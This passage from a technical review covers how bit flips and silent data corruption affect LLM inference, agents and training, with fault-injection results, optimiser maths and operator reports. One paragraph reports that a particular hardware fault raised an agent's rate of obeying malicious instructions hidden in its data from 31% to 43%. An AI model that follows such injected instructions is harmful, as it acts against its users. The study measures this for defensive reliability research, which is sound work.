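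Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty in an earlier study, *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, by injecting only one fault per answer. In more than 13 million injections, they flipped either one or two bits in an activation, or two bits in a weight because ECC would repair a single flip in memory. They divided the silent errors on grade-school mathematics problems into distorted text and subtly wrong answers, and subtly wrong answers were the majority in most tests.

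Weight faults produced distorted text in 13.28% of outputs, and activation faults in only about 1%. A flipped weight affects the calculation for every token, whereas a flipped activation at first affects only one. Two random flips in a 16-bit weight have a 12.5% chance of including the highest exponent bit, which is close to the 13.28% observed. Perhaps almost any flip of that bit in a weight makes the model produce distorted text, though one of the two models tested did so less often.

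### Model size and task difficulty

Larger models are not clearly more or less sensitive to a single fault. Sun and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and found no relationship between size and sensitivity. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* compared two sizes of model in each of three families, with mixed results. The larger model had the lower combined rate of crashes and silent errors in every family, but it was more reliable in only seven of 18 task-by-task comparisons. Wen and colleagues saw some larger models fail at lower bit error rates. We would expect this if models of different sizes were equally sensitive to each flip, because at the same bit error rate a model with 8 billion parameters receives more than five times as many flips as one with 1.5 billion.

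The studies disagree on how task difficulty affects vulnerability. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K was among the most robust tasks, and some models still answered correctly about 60% of the time with eight faults. Sun and colleagues found the same test to be the most vulnerable, with an average loss of 3.85%.

The choice of questions probably explains this better than the fault models do. The instruction-level tool is so slow that its researchers used only one question or passage from each dataset, and for GSM8K they chose a question that the model always solved without faults. The smaller GPT-2 solves only 1.14% of GSM8K questions, so one it always gets right is not typical. Two of the other tasks were scored by a different standard, the quality of a whole passage. The results compare only six examples, so they are weak evidence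 about difficulty in general.

Sun and colleagues used standard subsets of 100 questions for many of their tests and found an average loss of 1.65% on multiple-choice tasks and 3.2% on tasks in which the model writes text. A fault can change the scores of multiple-choice options without changing which one scores highest, whereas one wrong sign early in a mathematics problem can make every later step wrong. This evidence is better, but it compares types of task more than levels of difficulty.

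### Deployed models

Most of the tested models are far smaller than the leading commercial models and differ from them in design. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* describes chips for training and serving leading mixture-of-experts models, with training spread over hundreds of thousands of chips. It gives the training chip's speed in FP4, a 4-bit floating-point format.

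A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. *Not All Errors Are Equal* compares Phi, which has 3.8 billion parameters, with a mixture-of-experts version that has 41.9 billion. Weight flips while the model read the prompt lowered the larger model's scores by 0.66 points on the science questions and 1.50 on BoolQ, compared with 1.38 and 2.33 for the smaller one. The researchers attribute the smaller drops to flips landing in experts that the model wasn't using.

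However, that is the harm per flip, and the larger model has 11 times as many weights that could flip. If every weight is equally likely to flip and ECC repairs none of the flips, the total harm to the larger model would be five to seven times that to the ordinary model.

Sun and colleagues also found that a mixture-of-experts model withstood faults better than an ordinary model when writing text, but did slightly worse on multiple-choice questions. They used double flips and a different pair of models, so the fault model may explain only part of the disagreement. When they put faults in the router, it selected different experts in 78.6% of runs, and in 47.4% of those at least one token changed. The router is therefore sensitive, but it holds less than 0.1% of the parameters in the Phi model, so flips rarely hit it.

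The two studies agree that integer formats are the most robust for inference, followed by FP16 and 32-bit numbers, and that bfloat16 is the least robust. Sun and colleagues found that 4-bit and 8-bit integer versions of a model kept nearly 100% of their accuracy under double flips, because no flip can turn a small integer weight into an enormous one. The same should hold for FP4, but neither study tested it. Low-precision formats also usually store a scale factor that applies to a whole group of weights, and a flip in that factor could do more damage. *LLM-PRISM* reports a different order for permanent faults during training, with bfloat16 more robust than FP16 and an 8-bit floating-point format more robust than both.

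Reasoning at length gives a model the chance to correct itself. When Sun and colleagues flipped bits in the activations of two models reasoning about a mathematics problem, the final answers were almost as accurate as without faults. When they flipped bits in the weights, accuracy fell to about 90% of normal, which was still better than when the models answered without reasoning. But an answer of 10,000 tokens takes roughly ten times as long to generate as one of 1,000, so radiation would flip about ten times as many bits along the way, which could cancel the benefit.

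Agents extend the exposure because they call a model repeatedly and act on its outputs. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, flipped two bits in one weight and left them flipped for the agent's whole task. The study covers 6,814 runs with models of 27 to 30 billion parameters. In a test with several rounds of action, 11.3% of the faulty runs of Qwen3.6-27B ended in a "token storm", with the model repeating one token until it reached its limit, and none of those runs completed its task. Another 11.0% contained a malformed request to a tool, and the agent recovered from about a quarter of these by detecting the failure and trying again.

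Token storms are easy to detect, but some other errors are not. In a few runs, the agent wrote fluent text and issued a valid command with the wrong number or recipient. Rubey and colleagues don't say how common these errors were, and they call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs. Their own results show why this is needed, since one model completed 57% of its tasks with faults and only 51% without.

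### From a ranking to a frequency

These profiles all rank locations by how much harm a fault does once it occurs. As with any vulnerability factor, converting them to a frequency requires weighting each location by its measured fault rate and time in use. The third premise, that the sampled faults represent the whole run, becomes a practical problem at this step.

Rubey and colleagues picked one fault that had made an agent obey malicious instructions hidden in its data, and repeated the whole test with that fault in place. The share of successful attacks rose from 31% to 43%, while the agent did its normal tasks as well as before. Radiation rarely causes such a harmful fault, and averaged over random faults, the share barely changed, at 32.7% without faults and 32.5% with them.

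*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* weights the vulnerability of each instruction type by its share of the instructions executed, then adds up the results. The totals are within 30% of the failure rates from random fault injection. But both figures rest on the assumption that every executed instruction is equally likely to be hit, so their agreement can't confirm it. In the V100 beam tests by Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, tensor-core instructions had a much higher error rate than ordinary ones. A similar difference on the A100 would give tensor-core instructions much more weight, although their vulnerability per fault is among the lowest.

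The other language-model studies don't use measured rates either. LLMFI, Sun and colleagues, and Rubey and colleagues all choose flip locations at random. LLMEI applies the same bit error rate to every component, so components with more bits get more flips, but it ignores how long each component is in use. Single flips in weights should also count for very little on a data-centre GPU, because ECC repairs nearly all of them in memory.

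Researchers have done the full weighting only for other programs, as in Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues' GPU predictions. In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Coelho and colleagues use beam tests to make the faults they inject into TPUs more realistic.

The closest test for language models is Google's proton test of a transformer on its Trillium TPU, which measured the total rate of silent errors but did not break it down by layer, bit position or stage. Profiling the same model on the same chip would show which locations could account for that total, but measuring each location's fault rate would still require a beam test.

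## What a flip does to a training run

When a finished model answers a request, most errors do no harm beyond that answer, because the next request uses the same weights as before. In training, each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a wrong value can affect every later step and, once training ends, every answer the model gives. But training also adjusts the weights constantly, so it can repair damage that inference would leave in place.

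Invalid numbers are also a bigger problem in training than in inference. Yi He (2023), in *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators*, lists them as a major outcome of faults in training but not in inference. Number formats have a special code, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as infinity minus infinity. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one NaN can spread through a whole model within a step or two.

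### From one wrong value to every copy of the model

A large training run usually keeps many copies of the model, and each copy processes different data. In every step, each chip runs its copy forward on some text and computes the loss. It then works backward through the layers to compute the gradient, which shows for each weight how the loss would change if that weight changed. The chips average their gradients, and a program called the optimiser uses the average to update every copy in the same way.

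An error in the forward pass often shrinks before it does any harm, because normalisation layers scale large values down. If it doesn't shrink, it distorts the gradients of many weights, because the backward pass reuses the activations. An error in the backward pass is less likely to shrink, because that pass multiplies and adds gradients without scaling large ones down.

The averaging divides an error by the number of chips, *N*:

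$$\bar g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_k$$

If a bit flip doubles the gradient on one of 10,000 chips, the average is off by about 0.01%, which hardly matters. But a flip in a high exponent bit can make that gradient 4.3 billion times too large. The average is then about 430,000 times too large, and every copy of the model receives it. If the flip produces an infinity or a NaN, the average is also an infinity or a NaN, however many chips there are.

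All the copies then make the same wrong update, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Comparing checksums of the weights does catch an error that occurs later, when one chip updates its own copy. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao point out that this check doesn't address errors from the forward or backward pass.

Most language-model training also clips the gradient before the update. If the gradient's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a limit, often 1, the software multiplies every entry by the limit divided by the length. This prevents a huge gradient from causing a huge update, but one corrupted entry can make up nearly all of the length. Clipping then shrinks the correct entries to almost nothing, and the step loses the work of all the chips. In 32-bit arithmetic, the square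 of any entry above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ overflows to infinity. This makes the length infinite and the scaling factor zero, so the optimiser continues in the direction of its earlier updates.

The usual optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient *g* and one of its square. Leaving out small corrections, it changes the weight *w* as follows:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t$$

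$$v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

The learning rate η sets the size of the update, and the two β values determine how slowly old gradients fade from the averages. With the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, a corrupted gradient *G* large enough to swamp both averages makes *m* about 0.1*G* and √*v* about 0.032*G*. Their ratio is about 3.2 whatever the size of *G*, so the weight moves by about 3.2 times the learning rate. Over the next few dozen steps, as the error fades from *m*, the total movement reaches about 32 times the learning rate. Adam therefore limits how far one bad gradient can push a weight. Dividing *G* by the number of chips makes little difference unless the result is too small to swamp the averages.

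The error stays in *v* for much longer. Its effect on √*v* halves only about every 1,400 steps, and the weight hardly changes until √*v* is back to normal. If *G* is a million times the usual gradient, recovery takes about 20,000 steps, or about 500 with β₂ = 0.95, another common setting. If *G*² overflows, *v* becomes infinite permanently, so the weight never changes again. When Altenbernd and colleagues switched off clipping, a fault in the backward pass froze enough weights this way to stop training entirely.

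### How often one fault does lasting harm

The 2023 thesis describes an early and very large fault-injection campaign on training hardware, mostly with image networks. Simulating a million faults at the register-transfer level would have taken about 46,000 years, so Yi He studied the circuit description of NVDLA, an open NVIDIA accelerator, to work out rules for how a flip in each kind of flip-flop changes a layer's output. The thesis reports checking the new rules for control circuits against 40,000 detailed simulations. More than 2.9 million experiments on Google TPUs then applied these output changes to training runs on eight devices.

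Each experiment represented a flip of one random flip-flop in one random clock cycle, which resembles a particle strike more closely than flipping a random weight does. Depending on the network, 82.3% to 90.3% of the faults had no significant effect on the final accuracy. Most of those runs ended slightly more accurate than the fault-free one. The thesis suggests that the faults added useful noise, but normal variation between runs could also explain it. The remaining 9.7% to 17.7% of the faults produced invalid numbers or made training proceed abnormally.

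Yu and colleagues tested language models in 2025 by injecting transient faults into the forward pass, the gradients and the optimiser's stored averages. *LLM-PRISM* reports that their campaign took over 5,000 hours for more than 300,000 runs, or about one minute per run. A run that short can show whether a fault causes a crash or a jump in the loss, but it can't track slower damage. *LLM-PRISM* criticises earlier training studies for being too short to show delayed spikes or divergence.

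Altenbernd and colleagues used fewer, longer runs. They trained LLaMA-type models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU and flipped bits in the inputs of matrix-multiplication instructions. They fixed all random choices, so repeating a run without a fault produced exactly the same final weights.

One of their tests comes fairly close to a particle strike. Halfway through a 1,000-step run of the smallest model, they switched on a fault in the backward pass for a single step. The final loss was 4.30, the same as without a fault, and healthy runs with different starting weights varied by 0.006. When the fault lasted nine steps, the final loss was 4.35. In another test, they varied how often the fault occurred:

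| Steps with a fault | Final loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

*LLM-PRISM* found a similar threshold in 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models on 16 GPUs. It simulated a permanent defect that was active in only some steps. When the defect was active in 1% of steps or fewer, the researchers couldn't distinguish the final perplexity (a measure derived from the loss) from that of healthy runs, but damage appeared at 5% and above.

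These results suggest that training usually recovers from an isolated fault. But Altenbernd and colleagues ran the duration and frequency tests with only one bit position in one part of the backward pass, and other faults can do more harm.

### Bits, kernels and stages

Altenbernd and colleagues also flipped each of the 32 bits in a register that holds two bfloat16 numbers. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. Flips in the three highest exponent bits of either number led to NaNs, and flips in the next two raised the loss. In the inference studies, flips in the highest exponent bit caused most of the harm.

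Gradients are more sensitive because they are often tiny. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues explain this with the rule for flipping an exponent bit. If the bits of the exponent are numbered from 0 at the low end, flipping bit *j* from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by

$$2^{2^j}$$

and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. The exponent of 0.5 is 01111110, so the only high bit that can make it much larger is the highest. A gradient of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³, has the exponent 01010111. Its third-highest bit is also 0, and flipping that bit makes the gradient 2³² times, or 4.3 billion times, larger.

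Xia and colleagues tested this explanation by multiplying the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass, which multiplies every gradient by the same factor. They divided the gradients by 2¹⁵ just before clipping and the update, so training without flips was unaffected. During the backward pass, the scaled gradient in the example has the exponent 01100110, so flipping the third-highest bit from 1 to 0 makes the gradient smaller.

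The test injected faults at nearly every step, each in ten values. Scaling the gradients cut the final increase in loss from 0.0172 to 0.0003 for a Llama model with about a billion parameters, and from 0.0230 to 0.0011 for a smaller Qwen model. The scaling protects only the backward pass, so faults there probably caused at least 95% of the lasting damage in this test. But scaling can't protect the highest exponent bit, which is 0 for every number between −2 and 2.

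In their instruction-level study, Altenbernd and colleagues also found the backward pass far more sensitive than the forward pass. They put faults into one kernel (a routine that runs on the GPU) at a time. The 60-million-parameter model used five matrix-multiplication kernels in the forward pass and ten in the backward pass. The gradient's length before clipping was normally about 2, and only faults in backward kernels raised it noticeably, to between 100 and 10¹⁹ and sometimes to infinity.

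Faults in two of the forward kernels occasionally caused a small spike in the loss that disappeared at once. A fault in the forward kernel that seems to compute the attention scores raised the largest score to as much as 3 × 10²⁰ but had little effect on later training. More extreme values are harder to recover from. According to *ATTNChecker* (2025), infinities, NaNs and near-infinite values in the attention calculation can leave a model untrainable, forcing engineers to reload an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state).

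In the backward pass, a chip computes gradients for each layer's weights and gradients that it passes back to the previous layer. *LLM-PRISM* found that errors in the weight gradients had little effect on the final model, whereas errors in the gradients passed back, or in the outputs of the forward pass, often had a larger effect.

The paper argues that averaging dilutes errors in the weight gradients but not the other errors, because those act on one chip before any averaging. This is unconvincing for chips that each hold a full copy of the model, because all their errors reach the other copies through the averaged gradient. The difference more likely comes from how far an error spreads before averaging. A wrong weight gradient affects one layer's update, while a wrong gradient passed backward can corrupt the updates of all the earlier layers.

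In Yi He's experiments, the 5.5% of the accelerator's flip-flops that held the two highest exponent bits caused 31.9% to 44.3% of the unexpected outcomes, depending on the network. Certain control flip-flops, 9.8% of the total, caused another 55.7% to 68.5%. The language-model studies inject faults into numbers or single instructions, so they may miss much of this damage.

The effect of timing is less clear. *LLM-PRISM* found that defects did more damage when they appeared earlier in training, and concluded that models are more sensitive then. But earlier defects also stay active for more steps, so the comparison doesn't separate the two causes. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics* (Pei, Lausen and Karypis, 2025) provides better support for that conclusion. In models trained on defective machines, it found more harm during the warm-up phase,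 when the learning rate is still rising.

### Spikes that fade and damage that stays

The size of a spike in the loss is a poor guide to the harm corruption does. Xia and colleagues showed this with two models of about 130 million parameters. They corrupted the output of one model component at a time, in 1% of steps. They recorded the largest difference in loss from a healthy run and the difference at the last step, then compared both with the differences between healthy runs.

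The forward-pass components ranked differently on the two measures. Attention gives each token a query, a key and a value, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the other token's value the first one takes in. Faults in the values and in the multi-layer perceptron caused large jumps in the loss that later faded. Faults in the queries and keys caused only small jumps but left some of the largest differences at the end.

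Xia and colleagues attribute the small jumps to the softmax function, which turns the matching scores into shares that add up to 1. A share can't exceed 1, however wrong the score is, so no huge number reaches the next layer. But the model may take in information from the wrong tokens, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to fit that mistake.

The ranking stayed the same when the layer, the frequency of faults or the number of corrupted values changed. However, the faults were far larger than those most particle strikes cause, with four bits flipped in each of 100,000 values. The runs covered only 800 to 950 steps, and faults occurred throughout, so the last one may have come shortly before the final measurement. "Lasting" damage here means damage that was still visible after a few hundred steps at most, and some of it might have faded later.

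Yi He had already found delayed damage in other networks. In one pattern, a fault lasting only one clock cycle in the backward pass left values between about 10⁹ and 10¹⁹ in the optimiser's averages. Training accuracy then fell over 10 to 100 steps and stayed low. In most of the networks that showed such damage, accuracy was still low after twice the normal training time. The thesis reports that the same pattern later appeared in data-centre training runs and that engineers traced it to hardware.

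In another pattern, training accuracy looked normal but test accuracy was poor. The fault had corrupted a running average that some image networks store in their normalisation layers and use only in testing. Today's language models normally use normalisation that stores no such average, so this pattern is unlikely in them.

The weights are a very sensitive sign of corruption, although they can also differ between healthy runs. Every faulty run that Altenbernd and colleagues compared in detail ended with different weights from the healthy run, even when its loss was normal. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result on machines with real defects.

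*LLM-PRISM* looked for hidden harm by testing faulty models on reading comprehension and pronoun resolution. Models with nearly normal perplexity still scored lower than the healthy model. This suggests that relying on the loss alone can miss damage, but the evidence is limited. The tests used GPT-2 Medium, which has only 355 million parameters. *LLM-PRISM* excluded the smaller GPT-2 because it couldn't produce meaningful scores.

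### Which corruptions set off an alarm

Training software commonly checks the loss for infinities and NaNs and skips the update if it finds one. Other checks look for sudden jumps in the loss. Xia and colleagues compared several of these methods in 814 training steps with 813 faults, each of which affected either ten or 100,000 values. The table shows how much higher the Llama model's final loss was than in a fault-free run.

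| Protection | Ten values per fault | 100,000 values per fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0172 | Training failed |
| Alarm for infinities and NaNs | 0.0172 | 0.118 |
| Alarm for loss spikes | 0.0172 | 0.115 |
| Yu and colleagues' learned detector | 0.0168 | 0.094 |
| Altenbernd and colleagues' detector | 0.0108 | 0.0054 |
| *TrainSDC* | About 0 | 0.0006 |

The first two alarms prevented the large faults from ruining the run but did nothing about the small ones. With the detector by Altenbernd and colleagues, the small faults did twice as much lasting damage as the large ones. The detector caught most of the large faults, and the software repeated the affected steps, but many of the small faults went undetected and their effects accumulated. The Qwen model showed the same reversal, with final differences of 0.0139 for small faults and 0.0038 for large ones.

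Yu and colleagues' detector might do better than its figures in the table, because Xia and colleagues didn't retrain it for these models. Their own method also includes the gradient scaling described above, so its low figures don't come from better alarms alone. In the forward pass of the Llama model, its alarms caught only 43% of the small faults and 86% of the large ones. The final loss was still close to normal, so the missed faults probably did little harm. The method recomputes the queries and keys in every step and caught all faults there, but it missed every fault in the attention shares, however many values were corrupted.

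Altenbernd and colleagues instead look for a sudden change in the size of the optimiser's updates, and repeat the step when they see one. They tested this over 10,000 steps, with a fault about every 100 steps that lasted one to five steps. Uncorrected, the faults raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, from 3.25 to 3.37 and from 3.26 to 3.34 for the three model sizes. Repeating the steps returned all three losses to normal, and the check slowed training by only about 1%.

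The test switched the fault off during the repeated step, which is realistic for radiation but would be too optimistic for a permanent defect. But it used bits and kernels chosen because they caused clear damage without many NaNs, so it can't show how often a random strike would escape the detector.

The number format also affects which errors engineers notice. In *LLM-PRISM*'s runs of the smaller GPT-2, permanent faults crashed 16.7% in FP16 and left another 11.0% with a changed perplexity. In FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, 41.9% crashed and only 0.5% finished with a changed perplexity. An operator using FP8 would have more interruptions but fewer models damaged without a crash.

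Running every operation twice can expose errors too small to trigger these alarms, including errors that leave the loss unchanged. In *SpareTrain*, Park, Kim and colleagues reduced the overhead to between 3% and 14% by using idle GPU time and calculations that training often repeats anyway to save memory. They tested the method on up to 32 GPUs.

### From short runs to months of training

All these campaigns use fault rates far above the natural rate. The lowest rate that Altenbernd and colleagues tested was a fault in one of every 1,000 steps, or about one fault every 16 minutes on their GPU. By comparison, the rough estimate from Google's TPU test is one radiation-induced silent error per chip every 1,000 years or more.

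The gap in scale is just as large. According to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), training the largest LLaMA 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, took 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. That is about 21 million GPU-hours. A 10,000-step run of the largest model in the study by Altenbernd and colleagues took about 32 hours on one GPU.

Some of the results probably apply to larger runs. At Google's rate, even 16,384 chips would have only one radiation-induced silent error every three to five weeks, so training would have time to recover from one before the next. Altenbernd and colleagues estimate that each fault in their 10,000-step test set training back 30 to 40 steps. If the setback were similar in a million-step run, a few such faults would hardly matter. Averaging, clipping and Adam also process a huge gradient in the same way regardless of the model's size.

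It is much less certain whether small errors do lasting harm in long runs. With β₂ = 0.999, an error's effect on √*v* takes 1,400 steps to halve, which is longer than many of the test runs. A short run may therefore end before delayed damage or recovery appears. The learning rate also falls towards the end of training, which leaves less opportunity to repair a late error. In Yi He's experiments, late faults were the main cause of slightly lower final accuracy, and 17% more training brought accuracy to within 0.5% of normal.

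Errors can spread in more ways when training a large model than in a single-GPU test. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers split its layers, and often the matrices within a layer, across chips. The chips then exchange activations as well as gradients, and a wrong activation can reach other chips before any gradients are averaged. Many systems also divide the optimiser's running averages between chips. If one chip makes an error while updating its share, it sends the wrong weights to all the others, so comparing their copies of the weights no longer reveals the error. *LLM-PRISM* leaves the effect of different ways of splitting a model to future work.

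A direct test at full scale would require training the same model twice, with and without the fault, and keeping every other calculation identical for weeks. At 21 million GPU-hours per run, nobody is likely to do this often enough to measure small effects. Production records cover the right scale, and Lei and colleagues draw on 35 million GPU-hours of training. But in production, engineers don't choose where a fault begins, and they have no fault-free copy of the run to compare.

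## Silent corruption in real data centres, and radiation's share of it

Several companies have published figures on silent corruption in their training runs and server fleets, which involve far more hardware than any beam test. Before comparing these figures with a rate of radiation-induced errors, we need to know how the operator found the errors and which ones the method would miss.

### Counts from large training runs

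Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions to the job in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. Meta attributed six of the unexpected interruptions (1.4%) to silent data corruption, which it lists as a suspected rather than a confirmed hardware problem. In its account of operations, Meta describes tools for finding hung and slow machines, but no test for wrong arithmetic. The count also excludes any corruption that did not interrupt training.

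*Gemini* (2023) says silent corruption can be expected to affect training at the scale of Google's first Gemini models "every week or two", which is an estimate rather than a count. Google made its training software deterministic, so engineers could repeat a calculation exactly and see which machine gave a different result. It also ran test programs on idle and spare machines. These tests can find a defective chip but not a particle strike that has already happened.

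Two years later, Google had automated the search. In the training described in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious metrics and compared checksums of each chip's intermediate results. This located a faulty chip within minutes, which could take many hours in earlier runs. The system repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed genuine hardware corruption, which is 0.015% of all steps, or about one in 6,700. If a step took 20 seconds, the normal pace in one of Meta's largest training systems, the system would have found a corrupted step about every day and a half. It would have missed any corruption that left the metrics normal.

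The most detailed record comes from a later Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions, 37 of them (5.5%) under "Numerics/Silent Data Corruption". Some of these showed up as invalid numbers (NaNs), others as poor results when engineers evaluated the model. Automated tools handled most other failures, but the corruption cases often needed manual investigation, which took from several hours to several days.

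In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers identified the server that held those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. They also wrote a test that repeatedly trains a model on a single server, using the same data and deterministic routines. On a healthy server, every run ends with the same weights, so differing weights reveal a fault. The engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers.

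The later Meta run had 678 interruptions, at a rate of 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day. If each server has eight GPUs, the run used about 57 million GPU-hours and had 0.65 interruptions from silent corruption per million GPU-hours, compared with 0.28 for Llama 3. The difference doesn't prove that the hardware got worse, because the later run's silent corruption category explicitly includes NaNs.

Other operators describe the problem without giving a rate. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) names silent corruption as one of three new kinds of failure that Meta encountered when it began training on large numbers of AMD GPUs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* describes a test suite that runs fixed calculations on each machine and then tries to reproduce the fault across machines. It calls these tests costly and lists temperature changes, input-dependent numerical instability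 and race conditions among the causes of silent corruption. Race conditions, which are errors that depend on which of two operations finishes first, can come from software, so an operator's count of "silent corruption" may include errors on healthy chips.

### Processors that give wrong answers

Concern about defective processors predates these training runs. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, a paper from Meta, describes a case in which files went missing from a database. The software decompressed a file only if its calculated size was greater than zero. One processor sometimes calculated a size of zero for files that weren't empty, so the software skipped them. The machine's logs showed nothing unusual.

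The fault seemed random until the engineers ran the program in a single thread. They found that core 59 always gave 0 instead of 156 for the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³, but correctly gave 142 for 1.1⁵². They had to search 430,000 lines of machine code to find the faulty instructions. If the core had returned 155 rather than 0, the file would have passed the size check and the error might have gone unnoticed.

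Meta then ran tests on hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of processors with silent errors, or very roughly one in a thousand. Google published a similar warning, *Cores that don't count*, in the same year. Ma and colleagues cite both reports as evidence that defects in individual chips cause errors at certain temperatures or levels of use.

Google's later figures are more precise. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) examines "test escapes", chips with manufacturing defects that pass the factory's tests. It estimates that about 5,000 chips per million are test escapes, while the industry expects 100 to 500 at most. About 1,000 per million cause silent corruption, ranging from 318 to 1,857 across 11 computing platforms. Some of these chips work correctly when new but fail early. The estimates for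 silent corruption are lower bounds, because Google often found more defective chips when it ran further tests.

A defective chip gives wrong answers only some of the time. Google added checks to thousands of training workloads, covering 1% of their running time. The median defective AI accelerator produced 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every 45 days. For CPUs, the median in Google's test programs was 820,000 per billion hours.

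Mitra and colleagues also report how Google found the defective machines on one widely used server platform:

| Method | Share of defective machines found |
|---|---|
| Tests after installation, before any real work | 12% |
| Tests on idle machines or machines out of service | 29% |
| Crashes and other suspicious events | 49% |
| Checks built into users' software | 10% |

Each row counts only machines that the methods above it had missed. One rule for suspicious events flags a processor core if it accounts for at least 80% of a machine's operating-system crashes within 30 days, provided there are at least five crashes in at least three different functions. More than 70% of the flagged cores turned out to cause silent corruption. The rule works because a defect keeps causing crashes on the same core. A healthy core that crashes once after a particle strike would not meet the threshold.

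### What error logs leave out

GPU clusters also keep automatic error logs, but these record only what the hardware or software detects. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 855 days of logs from Delta, a system with 1,168 NVIDIA GPUs at the University of Illinois. The logs include memory errors that ECC could not repair, control processors that stopped responding and failed links between GPUs, but no single-bit memory errors, because ECC repairs those automatically. In the V100 beam test described earlier, single-bit errors made up 74% of memory errors, so the Delta logs probably omit most of the memory errors that radiation causes.

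One fault can also produce many log entries. An uncontained memory error on Delta persisted for 17 days because nobody reset the GPU. Cui and colleagues merge identical messages that follow each other within five seconds, but they deliberately count errors rather than underlying faults. They found that GPU memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as other GPU hardware. This is useful to an operator, but it can't show how many errors came from radiation.

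*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months and more than 150 million GPU-hours on two Meta clusters. Health checks run every five minutes, and the most serious ones test for problems such as inaccessible GPUs, broken links and unrepairable memory errors. A GPU that multiplies incorrectly could pass all of these checks.

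Even for failures that stop a job, Kokolis and colleagues call finding the cause "a challenging and noisy process". For example, a GPU may report that it has waited too long for data from the others. The network may have failed, or another GPU may have been stuck loading its training data and never joined the exchange. In the second case, the GPU that reported the error is healthy.

### Training on 15 defective machines

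Ma and colleagues studied real defects instead of injected faults. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for silent corruption. The tests put heavy loads on the chips and the links between them, and ran a short training job with known correct results. Some machines had passed these tests at first and began to fail only after being used for training.

The researchers trained the same model on each defective machine and on a healthy one at the same time. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, and the healthy machines all gave identical results, so any difference on a defective machine came from silent corruption rather than differences in rounding.

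The first experiment compared the defective machine's results for every attention and MLP calculation with the correct ones, then replaced them with the correct ones so that errors couldn't build up. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors. On the worst machine, an average of 2.9% of the values from the forward attention calculation were wrong, while the mildest made errors in fewer than one value in 100 trillion. Error sizes also varied enormously. At the worst moment on one machine, wrong values in the backward pass differed from the correct ones by an average factor of almost 10 trillion.

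The errors came in bursts separated by long error-free periods. Two machines had their largest burst in the first few steps, probably because starting a training job puts a heavier load on the system.

In the second experiment, the researchers let errors build up within a training step, compared the gradients with the correct ones, and then reset the weights to the correct values. This time all 15 machines made errors. The length of the error in the gradient was at most 5.1% of the length of the correct gradient in any step, and on 12 of the machines it never reached 2%. In a run with thousands of machines, averaging would further reduce the effect of one defective machine.

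Machine 14 rarely made errors in the first experiment, which compared results after every calculation, but its gradients were wrong at every step in the second. The comparisons had reduced the load on its chips, and Ma and colleagues think this reduced the number of errors. If so, close monitoring can make a defective machine appear more reliable than it is.

In the third experiment, the researchers trained models without correcting any errors. During pre-training, every defective machine had almost the same loss as the healthy one, but its weights drifted away from the healthy machine's. Machine 13 made no errors for 450 steps, and then its weights quickly diverged too. Most machines drifted at similar speeds despite their very different error rates. The researchers conclude that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and further training then widens the gap. The size of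 the drift therefore isn't a good measure of how many errors occurred.

They also fine-tuned the already trained Mistral-7B on six question-answering tasks. On CosmosQA, a reading comprehension test, the model fine-tuned on the healthy machine scored 90.79%, and most of those fine-tuned on defective machines scored within one percentage point of that. The errors changed no more answers than reshuffling the training data did.

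But the loss jumped on three machines during this task. Training recovered on two. On machine 6, the jump came near the end of training, and the final model scored zero. Even random guessing should get some multiple-choice questions right, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Models fine-tuned on the same machine for other tasks were normal.

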